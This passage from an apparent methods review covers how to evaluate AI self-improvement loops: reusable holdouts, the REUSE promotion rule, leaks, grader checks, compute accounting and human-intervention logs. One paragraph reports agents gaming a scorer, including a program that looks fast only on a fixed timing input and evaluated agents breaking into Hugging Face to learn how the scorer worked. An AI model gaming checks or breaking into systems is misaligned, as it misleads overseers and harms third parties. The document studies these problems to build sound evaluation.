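The Ladder is less effective against a submitter with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a test set is large enough if its size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several agents that share what they learn would be like one person with several accounts, so they need to share a single Ladder.

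Bertran and colleagues reduced the reply further, to a single bit indicating whether the agent's model beat the previous best. They also capped the numbers of submissions and improvements in advance. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, their basic bound on the error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The same inequality gives 1.9 points for a test used only once, so measuring the seventh improvement equally well would require about six times as many examples.

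On all eight datasets, agents that received only the one-bit reply did at least as well on untouched data as agents that saw the full score. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents may mostly have been choosing between methods whose effects were large enough for a yes-or-no answer to be sufficient. If so, the result might not carry over to a loop where only small improvements remain.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues gives more informative replies and protects the test with random noise. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares an estimate the analyst already has, such as the development score in the running example, with the result on the hidden set. The custodian sets a threshold, such as one percentage point, and adds a little random noise to it. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, the custodian confirms the development score. If they differ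 by more, the custodian returns the hidden score with more noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much a result reveals about any single record. It hides the small changes in score that an agent could otherwise use to work out the answer to a single question by slightly varying its submissions.

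Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance τ of the true value until the loop has overfitted as many times as the budget allows. The required test size grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, but much faster with the budget. An agent could therefore exhaust the test with a few dozen overfitted development scores, even though the same test could check a huge number of accurate ones.

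| Method | Reply to each submission | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One use after the freeze | None until the end | About 740 |
| One-bit Ladder, at most seven improvements | Better or not | About 8,100 |
| Ladder | Last released score, or a new rounded one | About 350,000 |
| Thresholdout, budget of ten corrections | Confirmation, or a noisy hidden score | About 69 million |

The table applies each published formula to the same target, an error of no more than five points with 95% confidence. The last three rows allow 1,000 submissions. The figures are numbers of questions that suffice under worst-case assumptions, and Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so Thresholdout would probably need far fewer questions in practice. In Bertran and colleagues' one-bit runs on classification tasks, the gap between validation and untouched data never exceeded 1.9 points.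 A laboratory with a few thousand questions has too few to claim the Ladder's or Thresholdout's guarantee, but it could claim the one-bit version's if it accepts a limit on the number of improvements.

### REUSE: an error budget for promotions

These methods protect the accuracy of a score, whereas REUSE, from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), protects decisions about which self-improvements to promote. It is meant to ensure, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that all the promotions in a run are real improvements.

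In each round, the improver proposes *K* candidates. REUSE runs each one and the current system on the same evaluation set and counts only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of these on average. REUSE promotes a candidate only if it wins so many that this would be very unlikely if it were no better. REUSE tells the improver which candidate it promoted, if any, but withholds the scores.

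How unlikely the result has to be depends on how many different histories could have led to this point. After *p* promotions, the error allowed for each comparison in round *t* is

δ(t, p) = α × w(t) × v(p) / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the error allowed for the whole run, such as 0.05. The term C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which *p* promotions could have fallen in the earlier rounds, and the powers of *K* count which candidate won each time and how many are now competing. The weights w(t) = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ensure that the errors over all rounds and histories add up to no more than α.

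The required evidence therefore increases during the run. Suppose the training-program loop tests one candidate per round on its 2,000 promotion questions, and the candidate and the current model disagree on a fifth of them. By Sun and colleagues' approximation, the smallest improvement that REUSE reliably detects is 3.2 points in the first round and 6.6 points in round 30, after three promotions. With 10,000 questions, these figures fall to 1.4 and 2.9 points. A loop that improves by many small steps would have to combine several before REUSE was likely to accept the result.

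Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in live loops where a small Qwen model adjusted a program that classifies forest land from tabular data. They did 30 runs, each with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round, and used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each promotion was a real improvement. They also tested promotion rules modelled on existing self-improving systems. With 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE made no false promotions, while the worst of the other rules made 89 out of about 429 promotions (20.7%).

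| Rule, with 2,000 examples | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary 5% significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Error budget split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Most of the reduction in false promotions came from using any significance test at all. REUSE's advantage over an evenly split error budget is that it gives each first-round comparison 50 times as much of the budget, so it can accept large early gains.

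Despite its 75 false promotions, the simplest rule produced a final system no worse than REUSE's. Many of those promotions probably made the system only slightly worse, or even improved it by too little for the 50,000 examples to confirm. REUSE is therefore more useful to a developer who claims that every promotion in a series was a real improvement than to one who only wants a better product.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluation set is a random sample of the relevant tasks, drawn independently of the starting system, the development data and the improver's own randomness. This would be false if the improver had memorised the questions. The second is that the loop receives no information about the evaluation set except the promotion decisions, which would be false if a log showed the agent which questions failed. The guarantee also applies only to the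 grader's score, so a biased grader could lead REUSE to certify a series of worthless changes. Sun and colleagues used a single task with fixed labels, so their experiment does not show how well the method works for agents that write code or do open-ended research.

### Leaks that a split does not stop

The most basic leak occurs before the loop starts, during the agent's training. If the training text included the final questions, the agent may have memorised the answers or learned which methods do well on them. Bertran and colleagues point out that neither short prompts nor one-bit replies would prevent this. They barred their agents from using pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where the models might already have seen the validation images. They also note that their agents improved gradually rather than starting with their best model, which is some evidence against memorisation.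 But they accept that addressing the problem more directly would require data collected after the agent was trained.

In the training-program example, the agent may have been exposed to the questions, and the small model may encounter them in training data that the agent selects. Searching that data for exact copies helps with the second problem but would miss translations and paraphrases.

Test material can also leak through the open web for as long as the loop runs. An agent that searches for ways to improve a model may find the benchmark's answer file or a discussion of its hardest questions. Bespoke Labs gives its agents no internet access. This is effective, but it also prevents them from reading new research, as a human researcher would. An alternative is to give agents a fixed copy of selected papers and software that the custodian has checked against the final set.

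Repeated submissions can leak information even when each loop submits only once. A laboratory might run 20 loops, send all 20 final systems to the custodian and announce only the highest-scoring one. If the systems were equally good and their scores had independent errors of one point, that system would appear about 1.9 points better than it was. The custodian therefore has to count submissions by organisation, not by loop, and publish the count with the result.

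People can also carry information from the final test into development. An engineer who knows that the last system failed on geometry may add more geometry to the next loop's data. This is good engineering, but the old final set then no longer measures the new system independently. The set also loses its independence if someone who wrote its questions later advises the development team. The custodian can at least record who has seen the questions or the results, and exclude those people from choices about the next loop.

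The agent may also try to reach or exploit the scorer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a test that times a small graphics-chip program on one fixed input, which an agent can exploit by producing a program that looks fast only on that test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The scorer's code and logs therefore need the same protection as the answer file, and the custodian should vary the inputs on which it tests a program.

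### Where fresh tasks can come from

A private set written in advance is the most convenient source of test questions. The custodian can try out the questions, remove faulty ones and have the set ready when the loop stops. But the risk of a leak grows as the set ages, because every use and every person with access adds to it, and a leak may go unnoticed.

Tasks written after the freeze avoid much of this risk, because neither the agent nor the frozen program can contain them. But the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test. The laboratory should therefore run the original program on the new tasks too, and never compare the final program's score on the new tasks with the original program's score on the old ones.

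Unpublished research is attractive for testing research agents because the questions are realistic and someone already knows at least one good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses such questions. The supply is small, though, and unpublished work may already have been exposed if the researchers discussed it in talks, shared their code or asked an AI system for help with the draft.

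Testing on future outcomes protects best against leaks, because nobody has the answers when the programs are frozen. The laboratory could freeze both training programs today and test how well their models predict the text of news articles published next month. Nobody would need to write questions or judge answers. But the laboratory would have to wait for the articles, and the test would suit only some claims, because a model can become better at predicting the news without becoming better at answering questions.

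For the training-program example, the best choice is probably a set of questions written after the freeze, following a specification fixed before the loop began. When tasks take months to write, a private set with a strict record of access may be the only practical option.

### Choosing and checking the grader

Fresh tasks are of limited use if λ is high, but comparing the final grader with the development judge is not enough to estimate λ. Chen and colleagues note that the estimate also requires a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias. They suggest using a check that runs the system's output, a fixed set of labelled cases, or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured.

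Researchers usually validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with experts. This rate can hide the error that matters most, which is accepting more wrong answers from the final system than from the first. Suppose both systems answer half of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer. It also accepts 10% of the first system's wrong answers and 20% of the final system's, which are more persuasive. The grader agrees with the experts 92.5% of the time across both systems, but its scores rise from 55% to 60% even though the final system is no more accurate.

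Validation therefore needs outputs from both systems, mixed so that the experts can't tell which is which. It should report the grader's errors for each system separately. In this example, checking 400 answers from each system would give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference in error. That would probably reveal the false five-point gain, but not a false two-point gain. The sample also has to come from the frozen final system, because a grader that was accurate on early outputs may not be accurate on the kind the loop learned to produce.

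Chen and colleagues' own research shows why this is worth doing. They used an AI assistant to record how published studies had evaluated their systems, and a human coder independently did the same for a random sample of 30. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the human in 174 of them. The assistant agreed with the final codes 81% of the time, but its errors tended to go in one direction. For example, it recorded that 66% of the sampled studies that remained eligible had used tasks that played no part in any selection, while the final figure was 41%.

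A reference grader is easiest to find when a program can check the answer. In Chen and colleagues' main group of self-improvement studies, 65 had tasks of this kind, and 57 of those relied on running the output or on known labels. The other 25 studies in the group had open-ended or mixed tasks. Of these, 15 combined different kinds of grader, five had no evaluation beyond the development tasks, four relied on a model judge, and only one used human raters alone for its final evaluation.

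Open-ended research is hard to grade because there may be no reference to check a grader against. Experts can check whether the code runs and whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they may disagree about whether the question was worth asking, and it can take years to find out who was right. Experts, like model judges, can also overrate a well-written but mistaken paper. Researchers with unpublished work know their subject best, but they may favour the approach they took.

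One solution is to turn research into tasks with a measurable result, as Bespoke Labs does. This gives a clear score but leaves out the choice of question, which is a large part of research. Another is to grade the parts separately by rerunning the code, repeating the main experiment on new data, and asking several experts who don't know the work's source to judge its importance. If the experts' ratings barely agree, a higher average rating is weak evidence of better research. The laboratory could then still support the narrower claim that its system produces results others can reproduce.

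### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so they cannot tell whether the questions are faulty or unusually favourable to the new system, or whether the custodian was careless or too close to the developer. Anyone can inspect a public benchmark, and many readers will find mistakes that a few question writers missed.

Releasing the test later answers much of this objection. Once the custodian retires the questions, it can publish them with the marking code and both systems' answers, so that anyone can look for errors and recalculate the result. The next claim will then need a new test, but the protocol requires one anyway. Before the release, the custodian can publish a random sample. If outsiders examine 100 of the 2,000 questions and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the whole set is faulty. The custodian must then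 remove those 100 questions from the final set.

A sealed commitment lets the custodian show that the questions it published are the ones it used, which release alone does not show. Before the first round, the custodian publishes a hash of the questions, the answers, the marking code and a long random string, which prevents anyone from testing guesses against the hash. After the release, anyone can compute the hash again and compare. A match shows that nobody changed the test after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good or stayed secret.

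A second custodian can help when a test must be kept secret or its tasks are too dangerous or expensive ever to release. This custodian writes a separate test to the same public specification, without seeing the first, and scores the same frozen systems. If each test measures the gain with a standard error of one point, results of 6.1 and 5.4 points would agree well, but results of 6 and 0.5 points would strongly suggest that one of the tests was flawed or had leaked. Agreement is less reassuring if both custodians hired the same question writers or drew on the same textbooks, since a single leak could have affected both tests.

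## How should compute be held equal and reported?

A six-point gain on a withheld test may come from a better way of improving systems or simply from more computing. To tell which, a developer needs a comparison at a matched budget, in which both sides get the same amount of a named resource. The right resource depends on the claim, and Chen and colleagues separate three questions. The first is how well the finished system performs with an equal budget per task. The second is how much improvement the improvement loop produces from an equal amount of search and training. The third is whether the loop was worth running, given everything that went into it, including failed candidates, evaluator calls, data and human work.

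### One result under three budgets

Suppose the training-program loop runs for 30 rounds and raises accuracy on the final test from 40% to 46%. The original and final programs both train a model in one hour on one chip, so the final program is better with the same compute per use. Suppose also that the original program would need three hours on that chip to reach 46%. Each use of the final program then saves two chip-hours.

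The table gives the cost of finding it, using a price of $6.88 per chip-hour, the Amazon list price for an H100 chip in September 2026. *AIProver* (2026) uses this price to calculate the cost of a system that turns research mathematics into machine-checkable proofs. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training 30 candidates | 30 chip-hours | $206 |
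| Runs that crashed | 6 chip-hours | $41 |
| Scoring the candidates | 3 chip-hours | $21 |
| The agent's tokens | 102 million | $145 |
| Final test, five training runs of each program | 10 chip-hours | $69 |
| Staff time to prepare the tests and restart jobs | 30 hours | $2,400 |
| Whole cost | | $2,882 |

If the laboratory then trains 50 models, the new program saves it 100 chip-hours, or $688. The loop has still lost about $2,200 at that point, and would break even only at the 210th model. If staff time were left out, the loop would show a profit of about $200. The same six points are therefore a gain under the first budget and a loss under the third.

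The first four rows make up the search budget, $413 in total. Whether that money was well spent depends on what else it could have bought.

Even the budget per use needs a careful definition. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gave every version of the agent the same dollar budget per task, which covered its tokens and the cost of running its code. The final version's prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter than the first version's, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could pay for more attempts. A comparison at an equal number of attempts would have missed that saving. But the budget did not include the eight-day search that produced the final version, so the result shows that the agent became more efficient, not that the savings covered the cost of the search.

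### The same resources without recursion

To credit the loop with the gain, the laboratory has to spend the same search budget in a simpler way and compare the results. Chen and colleagues found such a comparison in 33 of 90 studies. They give three options, which would work as follows in the running example.

- In best-of-N sampling, the agent writes N separate edits of the original program without seeing any results, and the laboratory keeps the best one.
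- With a fixed improver, the agent makes as many proposals as in the loop and builds on the edits it keeps, but its instructions never change. This comparison matters when the loop rewrites its own improver.
- In a larger search from the first system, the laboratory spends the whole budget on trying more settings of the original program.

If the best of 30 independent edits reached 45%, building on earlier edits would account for only about one of the six points the loop gained. The best independent edit and the loop's winner both need to be scored on the final test, because luck inflates the best of 30 development scores.

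The best score from a single set of N runs is a noisy baseline. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reduces the noise by collecting a larger pool of runs, taking every subset of N runs, and averaging the best scores from the subsets. For five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best score is 5.4 when N is 1, 7.1 when N is 2 and 9 when N is 5.

Simple repeated sampling is often hard to beat at equal compute. In Self-Refine, a popular method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares it with seven independent attempts and a vote for the most common answer. When both methods used the same number of tokens, repeated sampling did better for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*,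 found the same for larger agent systems on 216 competitive programming problems, whether they measured the budget in dollars or model calls.

Dong and Shigida also prove a rule for spending a fixed budget when a checker can recognise success. If an attempt costs c dollars and fails with probability q, the best solver has the lowest log(q)/c. For example, a solver that costs $0.10 per attempt and fails 80% of the time is a better choice than one that costs $0.50 and fails 40% of the time. One dollar buys ten attempts with the first, which all fail with probability 0.11, or two attempts with the second, which both fail with probability 0.16.

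These are short, self-contained problems, where an agent has little to learn from its earlier attempts. Results are more mixed for open-ended search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple baselines against ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, on nine problems. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four, and a plain loop that showed the model earlier attempts did so on six. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a search that learned from executed experiments beat best-of-N at improving the training of a small language model, at matched budgets of 160 and 240 samples. This task is the closest to the running example, so the loop in that example might well beat independent edits. But the search may also have used more tokens, because the study matched the number of samples and prompts that include earlier results are usually longer.

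*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to test whether an agent gains from its own history. Put n independent attempts on one side and m on the other. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so it falls on the first side with probability n/(n + m), which gives odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess players use and on which 400 points means odds of ten to one, the advantage is

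400 × log₁₀(n/m).

If every attempt uses the same amount of compute and ties are impossible, independent sampling therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the distribution of scores. An agent whose Elo rating rises more slowly than this with compute would do better to start over than to continue.

### Equal proposals and equal ceilings

Two methods that make the same number of proposals can use different amounts of compute. Suppose the training program is 10,000 tokens long and each round adds 2,000 tokens of notes. A loop that rereads the program and all earlier notes each round reads 1.17 million tokens over 30 rounds, nearly four times the 300,000 read by 30 independent edits that need only the program. If the one-hour limit were removed, an edit that doubled the size of the model could also double the compute used by a training run.

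Counting rules can leave out some of a method's work. In the protocol of *SpecEvo* (2026), which compares program-search methods, every program sent to the evaluator counts as one evaluation, even if it fails to run. A call that produces no program, such as one that only plans the search, doesn't count, though it still costs money and takes time. A count of evaluations alone could therefore understate the money and time used by a method that plans heavily.

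Equal spending limits do not guarantee equal spending either. *RSIGym* (2026) gave each of six AI agents $500 per run for five runs in which they improved the same base model. One agent spent $161.73 of its $2,500 and another spent $2,083.50. The best agent spent less than the second-best. The third-best spent less than the fourth but took about twice as long. When two of the agents got $1,000 per run on two benchmarks, three of the four results improved, but two of those three improved by less than three percentage points.

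Giving every agent the same spending limit is fair if the question is what each can achieve with $500, because deciding when to stop is part of an agent's skill. Judging whether one agent's method is more efficient than another's requires knowing how much each actually spent. Spending can also exceed the limit. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, notes that its software checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can go over it.

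The comparison also depends on when in the run it is made. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates the final score at a fixed budget, the area under the learning curve, and the resources needed to reach a set score. The single-fix and slow-climb loops from the first section tied on final score, but the single-fix loop reached that score by round 10, using no more than a third of the resources. Publishing score against cumulative resource use lets readers make all three comparisons.

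### What to count

Researchers mostly count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), chip-hours, tokens or dollars. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) converts chip time to FLOP with the formula

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If the loop's 39 chip-hours of search ran at 40% of that peak, the search used 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 39 × 3,600, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those chip-hours cost $268 at list price.

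| Unit | The loop's search budget | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ on the laboratory's chip | Omits the agent's model if its owner does not publish the FLOP per token |
| Chip-hours | 39 | An hour on a faster or busier chip does more work |
| Tokens | 12, 21 or 102 million | The total depends on the counting rule, and a token costs more from a larger model |
| Dollars | $413 | Prices change and differ between buyers |

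The choice between chip-hours and FLOPs can determine whether an edit counts as an improvement. If an edit raises utilisation from 40% to 60%, the program does 50% more training in the same hour. That is a gain per chip-hour, but it may not be a gain per FLOP.

FLOP counts are also ambiguous because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer who declares 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The smaller number is model FLOP, which counts each operation once, and the larger is hardware FLOP, which includes the repeats. A report needs to specify which it uses.

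Chip-hours can include time when the chips are idle. *AIProver* charges each system that ran a model locally for reserving two H100s for three days. That comes to 144 chip-hours and $990.72, or $0.32 for each of 3,084 attempts. This is a sensible measure of cost, since nobody else could use the chips while they were reserved, but not of how much work the chips did.

Tokens are the least standard unit. An agent sends much of the same text with every call, and providers store (cache) it and charge less for reading it again. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes three conventions, which count cached tokens in full, at a tenth or not at all. If the agent in the example used 10 million new input tokens, 90 million cached ones and 2 million output tokens, its total would be 102 million, 21 million or 12 million, respectively.

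Counting cached reads can reverse a comparison of token use. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports the tokens two methods used on a protein-design task called ALDE. Excluding cached reads, the new method used 7.5 million tokens and the older one used 14.5 million. Including them, the new method used slightly more, 350.4 million compared with 339.1 million.

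Reporting compute in dollars puts chips and tokens on one scale and reflects the discount for cached text. At illustrative prices of $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the agent's tokens cost $145. Without caching, the same 102 million tokens would have cost $550. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) therefore logs new input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately. But if prices fell, next year's loop would look more efficient in dollars even if it did the same work, and a laboratory that owns its chips does not pay list price.

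The best practice is to publish the physical quantities, then convert them to money at stated prices on a stated date. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, comes close to this. It reports that running nine methods on all its tasks took about $9,700 in model calls, 1,044 agent-hours and 286 chip-hours of evaluation.

### Borrowed capability

Some of a loop's most valuable inputs add little to its measured compute. The agent in the running example is a large model that took far more compute to train than the loop took to run. If it writes worked solutions and adds them to the small model's training data, the small model may improve, but mainly because a stronger model taught it. That improvement would support the product claim but not the claim that the loop discovered a better way to train.

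*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* has a milder form of this. The agents being improved ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the agent that rewrote them ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. Every version ran on the same model during the search, so a change of model cannot explain the rise in search scores. However, the experiment does not show that an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash could have found the same rewrites.

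*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) handles such inputs by including "declared external support", such as access to a teacher model, in its definition of performance. The laboratory can name the exact version of every pretrained model and give both sides of a comparison the same access to it. The version matters because a provider may upgrade a model partway through a run, which would make later rounds look better for a reason unrelated to the loop. The compute used to train a base model can be left out of the reported total if both sides start from the same one, but the compute used to train any model during the loop should be included.

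*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap reusable programs, shows how to enforce such limits. Each agent has one chip, ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens. It may call only the model it runs on, and these calls count against its tokens. It reaches the web through a proxy, an intermediate server that can record and restrict what the agent uses. The proxy is important because a downloaded dataset or published training recipe may contain years of other people's work, yet obtaining it uses almost no compute.

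### A compute log and who could check it

A usable compute log has an entry for every job and every model call, including those that failed. The entries record:

- the candidate concerned, the purpose (proposing, training, scoring or final testing) and the outcome
- the type and number of chips, with reserved and active hours
- the model version and the four token counts
- any outside model, dataset or web page used
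- the prices and dates behind any conversion to dollars

A log is easy to falsify by leaving out runs, so the most important check is whether its hours add up to the total compute used. In the example, the log accounts for 49 chip-hours, 39 for the search and 10 for the final test. If the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, shows that the chip was active for 65 hours, 16 are missing from the log. That is enough to train 16 more candidates, and undisclosed candidates would make the best development score less trustworthy.

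Researchers have developed this kind of check, known as compute accounting, mainly for export controls and international agreements. Under the method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cloud providers would combine each customer's allocation logs, billing records and usage data and report the totals twice a year. A provider could confirm a developer's total in the same way, but it would be harder to confirm what each job was for, and the total would omit any compute the developer used from a second provider.

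A laboratory that owns its data centre has no outside bill to compare with its reported compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that an inspector rerun a sample of the declared work and compare total declared use with the chips' capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters on the chip that could provide further evidence by counting clock cycles or similar signs of activity, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers sensors outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verified receipts for each job that do not reveal its code or data. Together, the receipts must add up to the data centre's full capacity.

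Scheduler and billing records would probably be enough for a published experiment, since the aim is to catch omissions and mistakes. Tamper-resistant meters are more useful when a developer has a strong reason to hide a large run. Neither can measure how much an idea from a downloaded paper contributed to the result.

### When everything grows together

Evaluators can rerun a single research loop with a matched compute budget, but they can't do the same for a laboratory's history. Over a year, a laboratory may hire more researchers, buy more chips and give everyone better AI agents. If progress speeds up, the timing alone does not show which of these caused it.

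Suppose staff numbers double, compute quadruples and progress becomes three times as fast. A common kind of model makes the speed of progress proportional to

staffᵃ × computeᵇ × the contribution of AI.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the extra staff and compute account for a factor of 2, and AI contributed a factor of 1.5. With a = b = 0.5, staff and compute account for a factor of 2.83, and AI contributed a factor of only 1.06. Both pairs of values fit the laboratory's figures exactly.

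Estimates for the whole field have the same weakness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when compute also grew rapidly, so progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite results from two models. In its baseline model, researchers' labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI labour could sustain progress without many more chips. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without extra compute.

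Forecasts of how compute affects AI progress can depend heavily on their assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But its main model treats experimental compute as the only input to research on algorithms. Adding human labour changes the estimated reduction from 50% to about 45%. Both figures come from modelling, not from measuring what happens when compute growth slows.

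Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how they distribute compute, how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a useful division of compute into what is used for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training the final model, because a shortage in any of the three could hold back progress. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of the compute that frontier laboratories give to AI-directed experiments. Better records would help, but even with complete records, the effects of the inputs would be hard to separate if they all kept rising together.

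Separating the effects of the inputs requires varying one while holding the others constant. The most direct design is a randomised trial that assigns comparable research projects to four groups. The numbers in this invented result are average scores for progress after three months.

| | Ordinary compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI agents | 10 | 14 |
| With AI agents | 12 | 20 |

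AI agents add two points of progress with ordinary compute and six with more. When a team gets both agents and extra compute, its progress doubles from 10 points to 20. No single share of that rise can be attributed to AI, because four of the ten added points appear only with both. A before-and-after comparison would have shown only the rise from 10 to 20.

In a cheaper design, a laboratory gives each team agents on a randomly chosen date and keeps the team's staff and compute fixed. Teams that don't yet have agents serve as the comparison, though they may benefit from tools and ideas that the other teams share. A laboratory can also rerun old and new training methods with both last year's and this year's compute. This separates the effect of better methods from that of larger runs, but it does not show whether AI or the additional staff found the methods.

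Results from trials on small projects may not hold for large ones. If labour and compute are complements in frontier experiments, agents could speed up work on small models considerably and still be held back by a shortage of chips at the frontier. Repeating the trial at several model sizes would show whether the benefit shrinks as experiments grow, although the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat more than a few times.

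## How can human input be measured and disclosed?

The training-program loop cost $2,882, of which $2,400 was for 30 hours of staff time. Staff could have spent those hours restarting crashed jobs or finding the idea that produced the gain, and a reader can't tell which from the total. To judge how far a loop runs without people, a reader needs to know what staff did, when they did it and what they had seen by then.

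### Where people enter a run

| When | What people may do | In the training-program example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose the problem and the metric | Ask for a better model from one hour of training, scored on 500 questions |
| Before | Build the scaffold | Write the agent's instructions and the promotion rule |
| Before | Supply seed ideas | Give the agent five edits worth trying |
| During | Repair failures | Restart a crashed job or fix the marking script |
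| During | Approve spending | Raise the limit when the agent's tokens run out |
| During | Approve, reject or redirect work | Veto an edit that exploits the marking script |
| During | Stop the run | End it after 30 rounds, or earlier because the score looks good |
| After | Check or edit the result | Tidy up the final program |
| After | Pick which run to report | Publish the best of several runs |

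A single run can include many approvals and redirections. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a platform where an AI system can request human review of a draft paper, an algorithm or a conclusion, and where people can also step in when the research could go several ways.

Claims that there was "no human in the loop" usually cover only the run itself and leave out the choices people made beforehand and their selection of results afterwards. Even a claim that lists exceptions may be incomplete. Intology, the company behind the AI research system Zochi, says that people take part only in preparing the manuscript, typically by making figures, formatting citations and fixing small errors, according to *zochi publishes a paper*. Scientific American reports that people also verified the results before submission and communicated with the peer reviewers. If the people checking the results could have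 held back a faulty one, they had some control over what the public saw.

Restarting a run can also shift human input from "during" the run to "before" it. A developer whose run fails may stop it, repair the scaffold and start again. The final run then has no interventions, although it depends on that repair. Wang's robotics loop needed about two human repairs for every change it accepted, and it would have looked far more autonomous if each repair had started a new run. The count of interventions should therefore begin with the first attempt at the task and include abandoned runs.

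### An intervention log

An intervention log has one entry for each time a person changes the run or makes a decision about it. These invented entries are for the training-program loop.

| Time | Role | What the person saw | What changed | Reason | Final test seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:10 | Engineer | An error message | Restarted the job | Full disk | No |
| Day 1, 16:40 | Researcher | Development scores and the agent's notes | Told the agent to try smaller batches | No promotion in six rounds | No |
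| Day 2, 11:05 | Manager | Total spending | Raised the limit by $100 | Tokens nearly used up | No |
| Day 4, 10:00 | Research lead | Final scores of two runs | Chose the second run for publication | Higher score | Yes |

The last column matters most for the fourth entry, because choosing between runs by their final-test scores made that test a selection set.

Approvals should go in the log even if they change nothing. If a person reviewed 30 promotions and approved them all, the loop would have kept the same programs without the review. If the person rejected two, the log shows where human judgement changed the loop's path.

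Software can record much of the human input automatically. *Scientist World* stores each research attempt in a version-controlled repository, which keeps every saved change to the files. An average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and contains 25 experiments and 35 saved changes, or about one change every nine minutes. If people and agents use separate accounts, the repository can also show who made each change. People still have to log what they read before making a change and what they discussed in meetings, because the repository cannot record either.

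The log also needs to show what nobody checked. Chen and colleagues, who used an AI assistant in their survey of published studies, list the groups of the assistant's codes that people reviewed and state that no human reviewed the others individually.

### Measures that disagree

A published summary of the log could give the number of interventions, the human hours, the share of decisions that people made, or the share of the gain that came from human ideas. The same runs can rank very differently depending on which measure is used.

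Suppose a laboratory reports a gain of six points from each of three versions of the training-program loop. In the first, an engineer restarts crashed jobs 40 times. In the second, a researcher spends 12 minutes suggesting a different model design. In the third, nobody intervenes while the loop runs, but the laboratory runs it ten times and a person chooses the best result. Each run involves 30 choices of which edit to try and 30 decisions about whether to keep it.

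| Measure, after the start | Restarts | One suggestion | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Human hours | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of decisions made by people | 40% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Gain that depends on a human idea | 0 of 6 points | 5 of 6 points | 0 of 6 points |

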